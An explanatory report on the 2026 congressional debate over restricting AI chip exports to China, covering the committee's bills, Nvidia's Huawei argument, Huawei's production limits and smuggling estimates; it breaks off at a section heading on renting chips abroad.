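# The debate in Congress over AI chip exports: Nvidia, China hawks and AI safety advocates

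## The committee's chip bills and how far they got

Congress is debating how far the United States should go to keep its most capable AI chips out of China. AI developers train and run their models on thousands of data-center chips at a time, and most of the best ones come from Nvidia, a California company. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China, mainly to keep the Chinese military from benefiting. The Trump administration tightened those restrictions in the spring of 2025 and then loosened them. In 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a series of bills to tighten them again and write parts of them into law.

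Nvidia argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei, its main Chinese rival. China hawks, the lawmakers and policy groups who prioritize keeping advanced technology from China over selling it there, argue that chips still get through the existing controls. AI safety researchers want exported chips to have a built-in way to verify their location. By December 7, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three of the committee's chip bills to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

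### Licenses, and who writes the law

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, decides which items need one and grants or denies applications, usually after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The requirement still applies after an item leaves the United States. A company that wants to move a controlled chip from Malaysia to China needs a license for the "re-export", and it can also need one for an "in-country transfer", which is a change of hands within one foreign country.

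BIS also announces in advance how it will treat applications of a given kind. A presumption of denial means the applicant should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review means officials weigh each application on its merits. For some of Nvidia's chips, the choice between these policies has come close to deciding whether China gets any.

These powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which lets the executive branch make the most important choices about chips, such as the technical thresholds and the standard of review. A president can therefore loosen the controls without Congress's approval, and Congress can reverse him only by passing a law. Bills to amend ECRA go to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate, so a chip bill needs support on two committees that otherwise have little to do with each other.

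A bill's first real test is the markup, the session where committee members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. Many bills go no further. To become law, a bill must then pass the House, pass the Senate in identical form and be signed by the president. Bills that have not become law when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one and repeat the whole process. The current Congress ends in early January 2027.

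Members of Congress attach measures that would struggle alone to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). ECRA itself became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019. The defense bill is also hard for a president to veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Marketplace that Trump wants the defense money and will have to sign almost anything that comes with it (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). But negotiators can still drop a measure from a draft NDAA. In late 2025 they dropped the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed and which would have made chip companies serve US customers first, from the NDAA for fiscal 2026.

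### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, making it weak enough to stay under the BIS thresholds of the time. In April 2025 the administration told the company that the H20 would need a license, which stopped the sales. In July the administration said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia and its US competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

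On December 8, 2025, Trump went considerably further, saying he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The government would take a 25 percent cut, Roll Call reported in *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. BIS followed on January 13, 2026, with a rule that replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and comparable chips with case-by-case review. Applicants must meet additional security requirements to qualify, a BIS spokesperson said in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

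Licensing figures that the committee released in November show that BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties by May 11, 2026, according to PBS News. The approvals covered 21 applications and about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military. Approved chips have not necessarily been shipped. Nvidia calls its shipments limited, and in November it said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite the approvals it held. But under a presumption of denial, BIS would presumably have approved almost none of these sales, and it changed that standard without a vote in Congress.

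### The committee's votes

The committee took up its first major chip bill of 2026 eight days after BIS issued the H200 rule.

| Bill | What it would do | Main vote so far | Status on December 7, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Let Congress review and block licenses for advanced AI chips bound for China and other countries of concern | Committee, January 21, 2026: 42-2, one present | Pending; Senate version in the NDAA deal |
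| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | Require exported AI chips to carry or come with a means of detecting diversion | Committee, March 26, 2026: 42-0 | Pending; in the NDAA deal |
| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) | Restrict exports of chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same | Committee, April 22, 2026: 36-8 | Pending; in the NDAA deal |
| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Extend export controls to chips that foreign users rent over the internet | Full House, January 12, 2026: 369-22 | Passed the House; pending in the Senate |

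Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the committee, modeled his AI OVERWATCH Act on Congress's review of foreign arms sales, which began in 1976, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The White House was hostile to the bill. David Sacks, then Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto, endorsed a social media post that accused its backers of tying the president's hands. Mast replied that the bill built on Trump's own limits on the most advanced chips. He said Sacks was free to advise the president to sell H200s, while he himself would advise the opposite. Only two committee members, the Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick, voted no, and neither explained why at the meeting.

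The bill won a lopsided majority. Its 42 supporters agreed that Congress should have a say over licenses, but they did not all agree that Trump's H200 decision was a mistake. The bill did not ban the H200. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said he wished it did, but he supported it because it would stop Blackwell sales for at least two years and give Congress a chance to review H200 sales. When Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, proposed a statement that selling H200s to China endangers US national security, the committee rejected it along party lines.

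Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present, which counts for neither side. His reservation was probably the most serious raised that day. "Congress is not a good regulator," he said, according to Roll Call. He worried that a congressional review at the end of the licensing process would hold up production, and suggested moving it to the beginning.

The Chip Security Act met no opposition, according to the action record that wtfvote.us keeps under *Chip Security Act*. The bill deals with diversion, the movement of a legally exported chip to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, credits technical help from the administration and comments from industry. Because the White House had helped to draft the bill, few Republicans had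 reason to fear a fight with it. The MATCH Act, from Michael Baumgartner of Washington State, drew eight votes against.

Baumgartner's bill was one of 22 measures that the committee approved on April 22, most of them about export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists the votes. Several of the bills would give BIS more resources. One would station more export control officers abroad (41-3), another would let the bureau hire outside experts (42-2), and a third would modernize its computer systems (39-5). Others would strengthen enforcement by raising civil penalties (44-0), extending the time limit for bringing a case from the usual five years to ten (44-0), and rewarding and protecting whistleblowers (43-1). A bill from Meeks would help exporters by speeding up license processing (44-0).

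The closest vote of the day was 25-19, on a bill to let the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy put proposed rules before the interagency board that reviews export policy. The Commerce Department currently writes the rules. Members agreed much more readily on how to enforce them.

The Remote Access Security Act has passed the full House, which puts it further along than any of these as a standalone bill. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote it because existing controls cover the physical export of chips, leaving Chinese firms free to rent the same chips in data centers outside China. Reuters reported in *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) that in mid-November lawmakers were still pressing for its passage.

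### Into the defense bill

Supporters tried the House first. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a chip security section to the NDAA text that the House was about to debate, which suggests that the text had none. Such an amendment needs the consent of the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate. For the fiscal 2027 NDAA, the committee proposed a rule that let members offer only the amendments on its list. The committee allowed more than 300 and blocked hundreds of others, as E&E News reported in *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*.

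On July 22 the House passed its NDAA by 219 votes to 206, with six Democrats in favor and seven Republicans against, according to MeriTalk. The vote was close and largely along party lines, although the bill usually draws support from both parties. According to accounts of the later negotiations, the chip provisions came from the Senate's text. Huizenga's amendment does not appear in those accounts.

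The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its own NDAA, which Bill Sponsor lists as *S. 4784* (2026), to the full Senate on June 15. On July 14, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and the AI OVERWATCH Act's lead sponsor in the Senate, announced that he had "secured" the act's inclusion in the bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). According to reports the same day, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act were going in as well. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, who rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the bill.

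"Secured" was too strong a word, because the chip provisions were only in a proposed manager's amendment, a bundle of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together for a single vote. The Senate had not adopted the amendment, and the bill was stalled. Four months later, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) still described the amendment as a proposal.

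### The Megaspeed affair and the December deal

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026. The bill, introduced by the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The same month, the full House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cover remote access to controlled chips through cloud services.

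House Speaker Mike Johnson said on the day of the resignation that a consensus was developing on limiting chip exports to China, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, supported an investigation. That night Mast and the chairs of two other House panels asked Huang to sit for a closed-door interview on December 1. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, called Huang to a public hearing on December 3.

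The chip provisions had been in the Senate draft since July, so the scandal did not produce them, but they had lacked momentum and the agreement of Scott, whose committee has jurisdiction over export controls. He agreed on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. According to a Politico report excerpted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), this was the first time he had signaled support for the bills. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the deal needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it. It is hard to know whether he would have agreed without the scandal, but the timing makes a connection look likely.

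The ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would now last at least 18 months, rather than the minimum of two years Meeks had mentioned in January. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act, so that foreign toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a flat ban. The text also covered remote access, using language that Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed in the Senate.

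On Saturday, December 5, Banks told a defense forum in California that the Senate was "about to" pass the measures, IANS reports in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He also said that over 60 percent of Americans oppose sending the highest-end chips to China. In the survey he was citing, slightly fewer, 57 percent, said the government should strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, while 36 percent said it should not. The survey does include a 64 percent figure, but that is the share who want chip trade policy to put preventing a Chinese military advantage first.

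The administration's position is less clear. After the resignation, it acted on its own. On November 16, BIS issued a rule, effective immediately, requiring overseas data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. ABC News reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that the rule also adds license requirements for chip sales to five countries with a higher risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. His statement is hard to reconcile with the part of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would let Congress block H200 licenses. It does not conflict with the Blackwell ban, because the administration already bars those sales.

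Mike Waltz, the incoming White House press secretary, did not take a position on the NDAA either. On December 6 he said that sending advanced US technology to China is "banned by law", according to Prokerala's *Incoming White House press secretary says China chip exports 'banned by law'*. The ban on Blackwell chips comes from BIS rules, which the administration can rewrite on its own, as it did for the H200. This is why supporters of the AI OVERWATCH Act want the ban in a statute. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace that the odds of at least a couple of the measures passing were as high as 65 percent, and that he expected the White House to extract concessions in return.

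As of December 7, 2026, exporters must follow ECRA and the rules BIS has written under it, including the January rule on the H200 and the November rule on remote access. The AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts depend on a defense bill that Congress has not yet passed. The April bills on staffing, penalties and whistleblowers are not named in the reported deal.

One export-control bill from the committee appears to have become law in this Congress. H.R. 1316, which Trump signed on August 19, 2025, requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on license applications for exports to blacklisted companies in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The law does not change who decides whether to grant those licenses.

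## Nvidia's argument that export controls help Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that when the US government stops his company from selling chips in China, Huawei is left without a serious foreign rival there. In May 2025 he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in a closed-door meeting that companies without access to American platforms would turn to Huawei, according to GuruFocus' *Nvidia Faces $5.5 Billion Hit as Huang Flags Huawei AI Challenge* (2025). Later that month, at a trade show in Taiwan, he said export control "was a failure" (Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025)).

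Huang made the same case under oath on December 1, 2026, when members of two House committees questioned him. He had resigned and returned as chief executive the month before (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)), amid scrutiny of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. In his prepared remarks, he said, "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G" (EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026)). Huawei became the world's largest supplier of mobile network equipment while the United States had no comparable company.

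### From a blocked sale to a Chinese standard

Nvidia argues that Chinese companies that cannot buy its chips would buy from Huawei, which would spend the revenue on better chips. Chinese programmers would learn to write for Huawei's chips and stop writing for Nvidia's. Huawei would then have a complete system, tested on a huge home market, that it could sell to other countries.

Much of Nvidia's argument rests on CUDA, the software it introduced almost two decades ago for running code on its chips. A great deal of AI code depends on CUDA. A developer who moves to Huawei has to adapt that code to Huawei's software, CANN, and find substitutes for tools that CANN does not yet have. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that CUDA's real protection from competitors is its programmability and the depth of its ecosystem, according to The Transcript Desk, in *Will Nvidia's moat persist?* If he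 is right, when Chinese developers leave, Nvidia loses the code they would have written for CUDA as well as revenue.

Huang's second argument is hard to reconcile with his first. In 2026 he said that China has "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" (Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). A year earlier he had told Chinese state television that China's AI would keep advancing even without Nvidia (Geopolitechs, 2025). If China already has enough chips, selling it more does little harm, but it is harder to see why Chinese companies would stay dependent on Nvidia. The two claims can both hold if China has enough for its military and its commercial developers want more. Nvidia and AMD asked for licenses to sell more than 3.4 million chips there, which suggests that such demand exists.

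### What Nvidia has at stake

Nvidia has a large financial interest in the Chinese market, though that does not make Huang wrong. In fiscal 2022, which ended about eight months before the first controls, Nvidia reported $7.1 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, or about 26 percent of its total. In fiscal 2025 it reported $17.1 billion, or 13 percent. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed under the limits, and its sales to China grew for more than two years under the controls. China's share of revenue fell because sales elsewhere grew faster.

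The April 2025 license requirement for the H20 hurt Nvidia far more. The company initially expected it to cost $5.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. On May 28, 2025, Huang told investors that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry". In the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, H200 shipments to customers based in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, EconoTimes reports. Huang is mostly defending a chance of future sales, in a market about three times the size of Nvidia's China business in its best year before the H20 restrictions.

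His opponents have commercial interests too. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, which would have less computing power under that policy.

### Who is keeping Nvidia out of China

Nvidia has lost ground in China. Huang said in May 2025 that its market share had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and in October he said it was zero. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the brokerage Bernstein puts the share at roughly 40 percent for 2025 and expects about 8 percent by the end of 2026, with Huawei at about 50 percent. The estimates for 2025 conflict less than they seem to, because Huang was describing Nvidia's share after H20 sales had dried up, while Bernstein's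 figure covers the whole year and probably includes the H20s sold in the early months.

Market share is also a poor measure of whether Huawei has replaced Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia sells 60 chips in China, Huawei sells 20 and other companies sell 20, which gives Huawei a fifth of the market. If Nvidia leaves and the others sell no more chips than before, Huawei's share rises to half, even though China gets 60 fewer chips.

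Nvidia's sales barely recovered after the United States loosened its rules in January 2026 and began to approve H200 sales, which suggests that Washington was not the main obstacle. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling every H200 that its licenses covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its fiscal year. When asked in December 2025 whether Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the H200, Huang said, "We have no clue," according to Taipei Times (2025).

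Beijing wanted domestic chips well before the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's. The Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 AI processor in 2019, three years before the controls. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. But they have not shut Nvidia out completely. Mills reports that in late September 2026 China's industry ministry asked ByteDance and Alibaba for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia workstation chip. The government appears to be rationing foreign chips while Chinese suppliers catch up.

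Without US controls, Nvidia would almost certainly have sold more in China, perhaps for years. Chinese companies preferred its chips, and Beijing's encouragement alone had not persuaded many of them to switch. The controls gave them a reason to switch, because Washington could cut off their supplier overnight, as it did with the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made things worse in July 2025 when he said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting. Huang's argument is therefore fairly persuasive as a criticism of US policy from 2022 to 2025, but weaker as advice to Congress now, because lifting a US restriction no longer brings the customers back.

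The comparison also depends on which controls would be lifted. Limits on Nvidia's sales protect Huawei from a competitor, but separate US rules have hurt it badly. Since 2020, those rules have kept Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips and has the best chip factories in the world. They have also restricted China's access to advanced memory and chipmaking machines. Without any controls, Huawei would have to compete with Nvidia in China, but it could also have its chips made by TSMC.

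### How many chips Huawei can make

China hawks reply that a blocked Nvidia sale helps Huawei only if Huawei has a chip to sell instead. Estimates of its output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a government assessment he gave without publishing a method. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans, that the company meant to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Three months later, White House officials deciding on the H200 were using an estimate of "a few million" for the same chip and year, according to a news report quoted in a letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025).

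Some of the confusion about Huawei's output comes from counting different things. Each 910C contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, so a forecast of 1.6 million dies means at most 800,000 chips. Neither figure reaches a few million. Production targets also differ from capacity, and both can be well above what a company ships.

Huang's case is much stronger if the White House estimate of Huawei's output is right than if the lower ones are. A 910C performs roughly 800 trillion operations per second in a number format common in AI training, against about 990 trillion for an H200. On that measure, the 600,000 910Cs Huawei planned to make in the year equal slightly under half a million H200s. BIS had approved the sale of almost 880,000 H200s and comparable chips by May 2026, and those chips, if shipped, would have given China more computing power than Huawei's planned output.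 With three million 910Cs, Huawei could have covered most of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

White House officials also concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a system built from Blackwell chips. They may well be right, but the Huawei system uses 384 chips and the Nvidia system 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that CloudMatrix had more total computing power and drew almost four times as much electricity. The House Select Committee on the CCP described this approach as an attempt to get around US controls by linking ever larger numbers of weaker chips. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate the extra power use. The number of chips is a much bigger problem, because Huawei is short of them and CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many as the NVL72.

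Shortages of memory and processors limit Huawei's output of AI chips. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of it, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would use memory of its own design. Processors are scarce because SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits and must use an older generation. Huawei's early output also overstates what Chinese factories can make, because it included chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through other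 companies despite the US ban.

In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the total output of Huawei and Nvidia, using Huawei's published plans for future chips and generous assumptions about its production. He estimated Huawei's AI computing power at about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2 percent in 2027. McGuire favors strict controls, and he measured Huawei against Nvidia's worldwide sales, a much higher bar than the Chinese market alone. The projected decline still bears on Huang's argument, because if revenue from a protected market were already funding rapid catch-up, the gap should be narrowing.

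### Leaving CUDA, and selling abroad

Chinese AI developers have been slow to train their models on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had then tried to train a successor on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after persistent technical problems. In July 2026 the White House's top science official accused Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, of copying Anthropic's technology and said the company had probably used Nvidia chips to build its Kimi model, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026).

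Switching away from CUDA is easier for running finished models than for training them, and the shift has begun there. An experimental model that DeepSeek released in September 2025 worked on Huawei's chips from the first day. Huang could fairly say that this is how an ecosystem starts, but Chinese policy would push developers toward Huawei even without export controls.

There is little evidence for the last step, competition in other countries. Huang says that Huawei is now exporting its technology around the world. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering a few thousand chips, but had not closed a deal. While Huawei is short of chips, each one it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers.

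Huang's argument is strongest where the United States restricts sales to countries other than China. A buyer in the Gulf that cannot get Nvidia chips may well choose Huawei, and Beijing is not discouraging it from buying American chips. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang called this "a great reversal of a wrong policy". The committee seems to accept this part of his argument. On April 22, 2026, it approved a bill to promote exports of American AI systems worldwide and another that would require a competitive market review of some license applications.

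### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act builds on the critics' reply that Huawei's weakness is manufacturing. It would try to preserve that weakness by restricting China's access to chipmaking tools. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, its chairman, Brian Mast, said, "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

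The bill covers the machines and parts that are most important for making advanced chips. It requires the Secretaries of Commerce and State to identify which of these the United States and its allies should control, and which Chinese factories do advanced manufacturing. Allies matter because American companies do not make everything a chip factory needs. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines and the main maker of the older machines that SMIC relies on, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. The bill gives allied governments 150 days to align their controls with Washington's. If they do not, the United States can act alone, since it already claims authority over some foreign-made machines that contain or depend on American technology.

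Servicing may matter as much as new sales. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers, and without them its output gradually declines. A ban on servicing would therefore affect machines China has already bought. The softer version in the December deal requires US permission for servicing instead. This avoids an immediate break with allies, but it returns the decision to the executive branch, whose freedom to approve H200 sales had alarmed many committee members.

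Toolmakers have a lot to lose, since China accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025. The Dutch and Japanese governments resisted earlier American requests to restrict servicing, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Japanese officials feared China would retaliate by cutting off critical minerals. American toolmakers, by contrast, have complained for years that US rules force them to leave Chinese factories that foreign rivals can keep supplying, a problem the MATCH Act would help fix.

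Huang's argument also applies to chipmaking tools. A Chinese factory that cannot buy from ASML becomes a customer for Chinese toolmakers, which gain a protected market. But replacing a lithography machine is probably much harder than replacing a chip, because a single machine depends on thousands of specialized suppliers. The MATCH Act is a bet that replacing the machines will take long enough for the lead in AI to matter.

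### Lobbying over the defense bill

Nvidia's clearest success came in late 2025, against the GAIN AI Act. The bill, backed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition. Amazon and Microsoft, both large buyers of Nvidia's chips, supported the bill.

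The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the NDAA in October. On December 3, 2025, Huang met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee (Brown (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). According to The National (2025), he was pushing senators to remove a provision that would make it harder to sell chips to China, which fits the description of the GAIN AI Act. Four days later, congressional leaders released a final NDAA without the act, and the next day Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. The White House also objected to the act, so its removal cannot be attributed to Huang's lobbying alone.

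Warren said Huang should testify publicly and under oath instead of meeting senators in private. She invited Nvidia to a Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, but the company declined in a letter (NVIDIA, 2026). The senators heard instead from supporters of export controls such as David Feith, a former National Security Council official, who called the controls important to preserving America's advantages over China (Feith, 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*).

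Nvidia tried again that September, when it and AMD asked the White House and senior Commerce Department officials to get the AI OVERWATCH Act and other chip provisions removed from the new NDAA or weakened, Mills writes, citing Politico. The companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up the development of China's own chip industry. The provisions survived, although the ban on Blackwell sales became shorter and the MATCH Act milder. No public evidence shows how much the companies influenced those changes.

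### What Huang told Congress in December 2026

Huang was more conciliatory when he finally testified in public on December 3, 2026. His written statement to the Senate Banking Committee did not mention Huawei, and it neither endorsed nor opposed any bill by name. "The U.S. government sets policy," he wrote, and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). That commits Nvidia to obeying the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts if they pass.

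He did set out some principles, including that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, which is the mildest form of the Huawei argument. He also wrote that "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first". This was the stated purpose of the GAIN AI Act, which his company had helped to defeat a year earlier. A company can share a bill's aim and object to its method, but a senator who wanted to revive the bill could now quote him.

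Huang has conceded less on sales to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the senators American companies should be free to compete abroad with older generations of chips, as long as the government allows it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this "totally unacceptable". Two days earlier he had gone further and told House members that selling Blackwells to China would be good for America, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The wording comes from highlights his critics chose, but it is consistent with what he has argued since 2025. His position conflicts with the AI OVERWATCH Act's temporary ban on those sales.

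## The China hawks' argument about smuggling, cloud access and licenses

Huang's critics in Congress think Chinese companies get around the controls too easily. They can smuggle chips, rent them in other countries or, since January 2026, buy fairly powerful ones under a US license. The committee has a bill for each route: the Chip Security Act for smuggling, the Remote Access Security Act for rentals and the AI OVERWATCH Act for licenses. Better policing would help only against smuggling, because rentals were mostly legal until November 2026 and licensed sales are still legal.

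### How many chips smugglers have moved

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they estimate the total from indirect evidence. In a 2025 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used public evidence in a probabilistic model, which turns a range of guesses about each unknown into a range of totals. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, the predecessor to Nvidia's H200, but Grunewald and Fist called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

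The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence and a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, about a quarter of the computing power China got from legal purchases and its own factories. At the median, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's total computing power, and at the top of the range more than half.

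The low end is therefore based on known cases, though some are still only accusations. The true figure is probably higher because much smuggling goes undetected, but how much higher is mostly guesswork.

Trade statistics also point to possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers might declare their goods to Chinese customs because importing Nvidia chips breaks American law, not Chinese law. The gap is consistent with the smuggling estimates but doesn't prove them, since two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

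### Guilty pleas, charges and Megaspeed

The proven cases are fairly small. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The Justice Department announced the pleas on December 8, the same day Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

The Super Micro case is much larger, but the allegations are unproven. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of a Super Micro co-founder and two other people linked to the company, which is based in California and builds servers around Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that the three sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which had them repackaged and sent to China, and that the defendants set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors say at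 least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, which runs data centers in Southeast Asia, smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. Its links to China do not prove smuggling, because a data center company could legally serve Chinese customers while keeping every chip where it was supposed to be. To show diversion, investigators would have to find that chips are missing.

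Nvidia long denied that there was a problem, and in May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. A month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia inspect some of the boxes at its data centers, and that he had known since 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed.

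On December 3, 2026, Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He did not say how many, and he did not blame Megaspeed. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having misled the public, he answered that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). His admission settles whether smuggling happens, but not how much there is or whether Nvidia should have acted sooner.

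BIS has few people to check for smuggling. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025 and $235 million in fiscal 2026, and its staff of fewer than 600 also writes the rules and processes licenses for many other goods. As of 2023, a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth more than ten times the bureau's annual budget. More officers would help, but if the allegation about dummy servers is true, an officer who counts the machines in a data center can still miss the smuggling. This is the hawks' main reason for supporting the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to come with a means of detecting diversion.

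### Renting chips abroad

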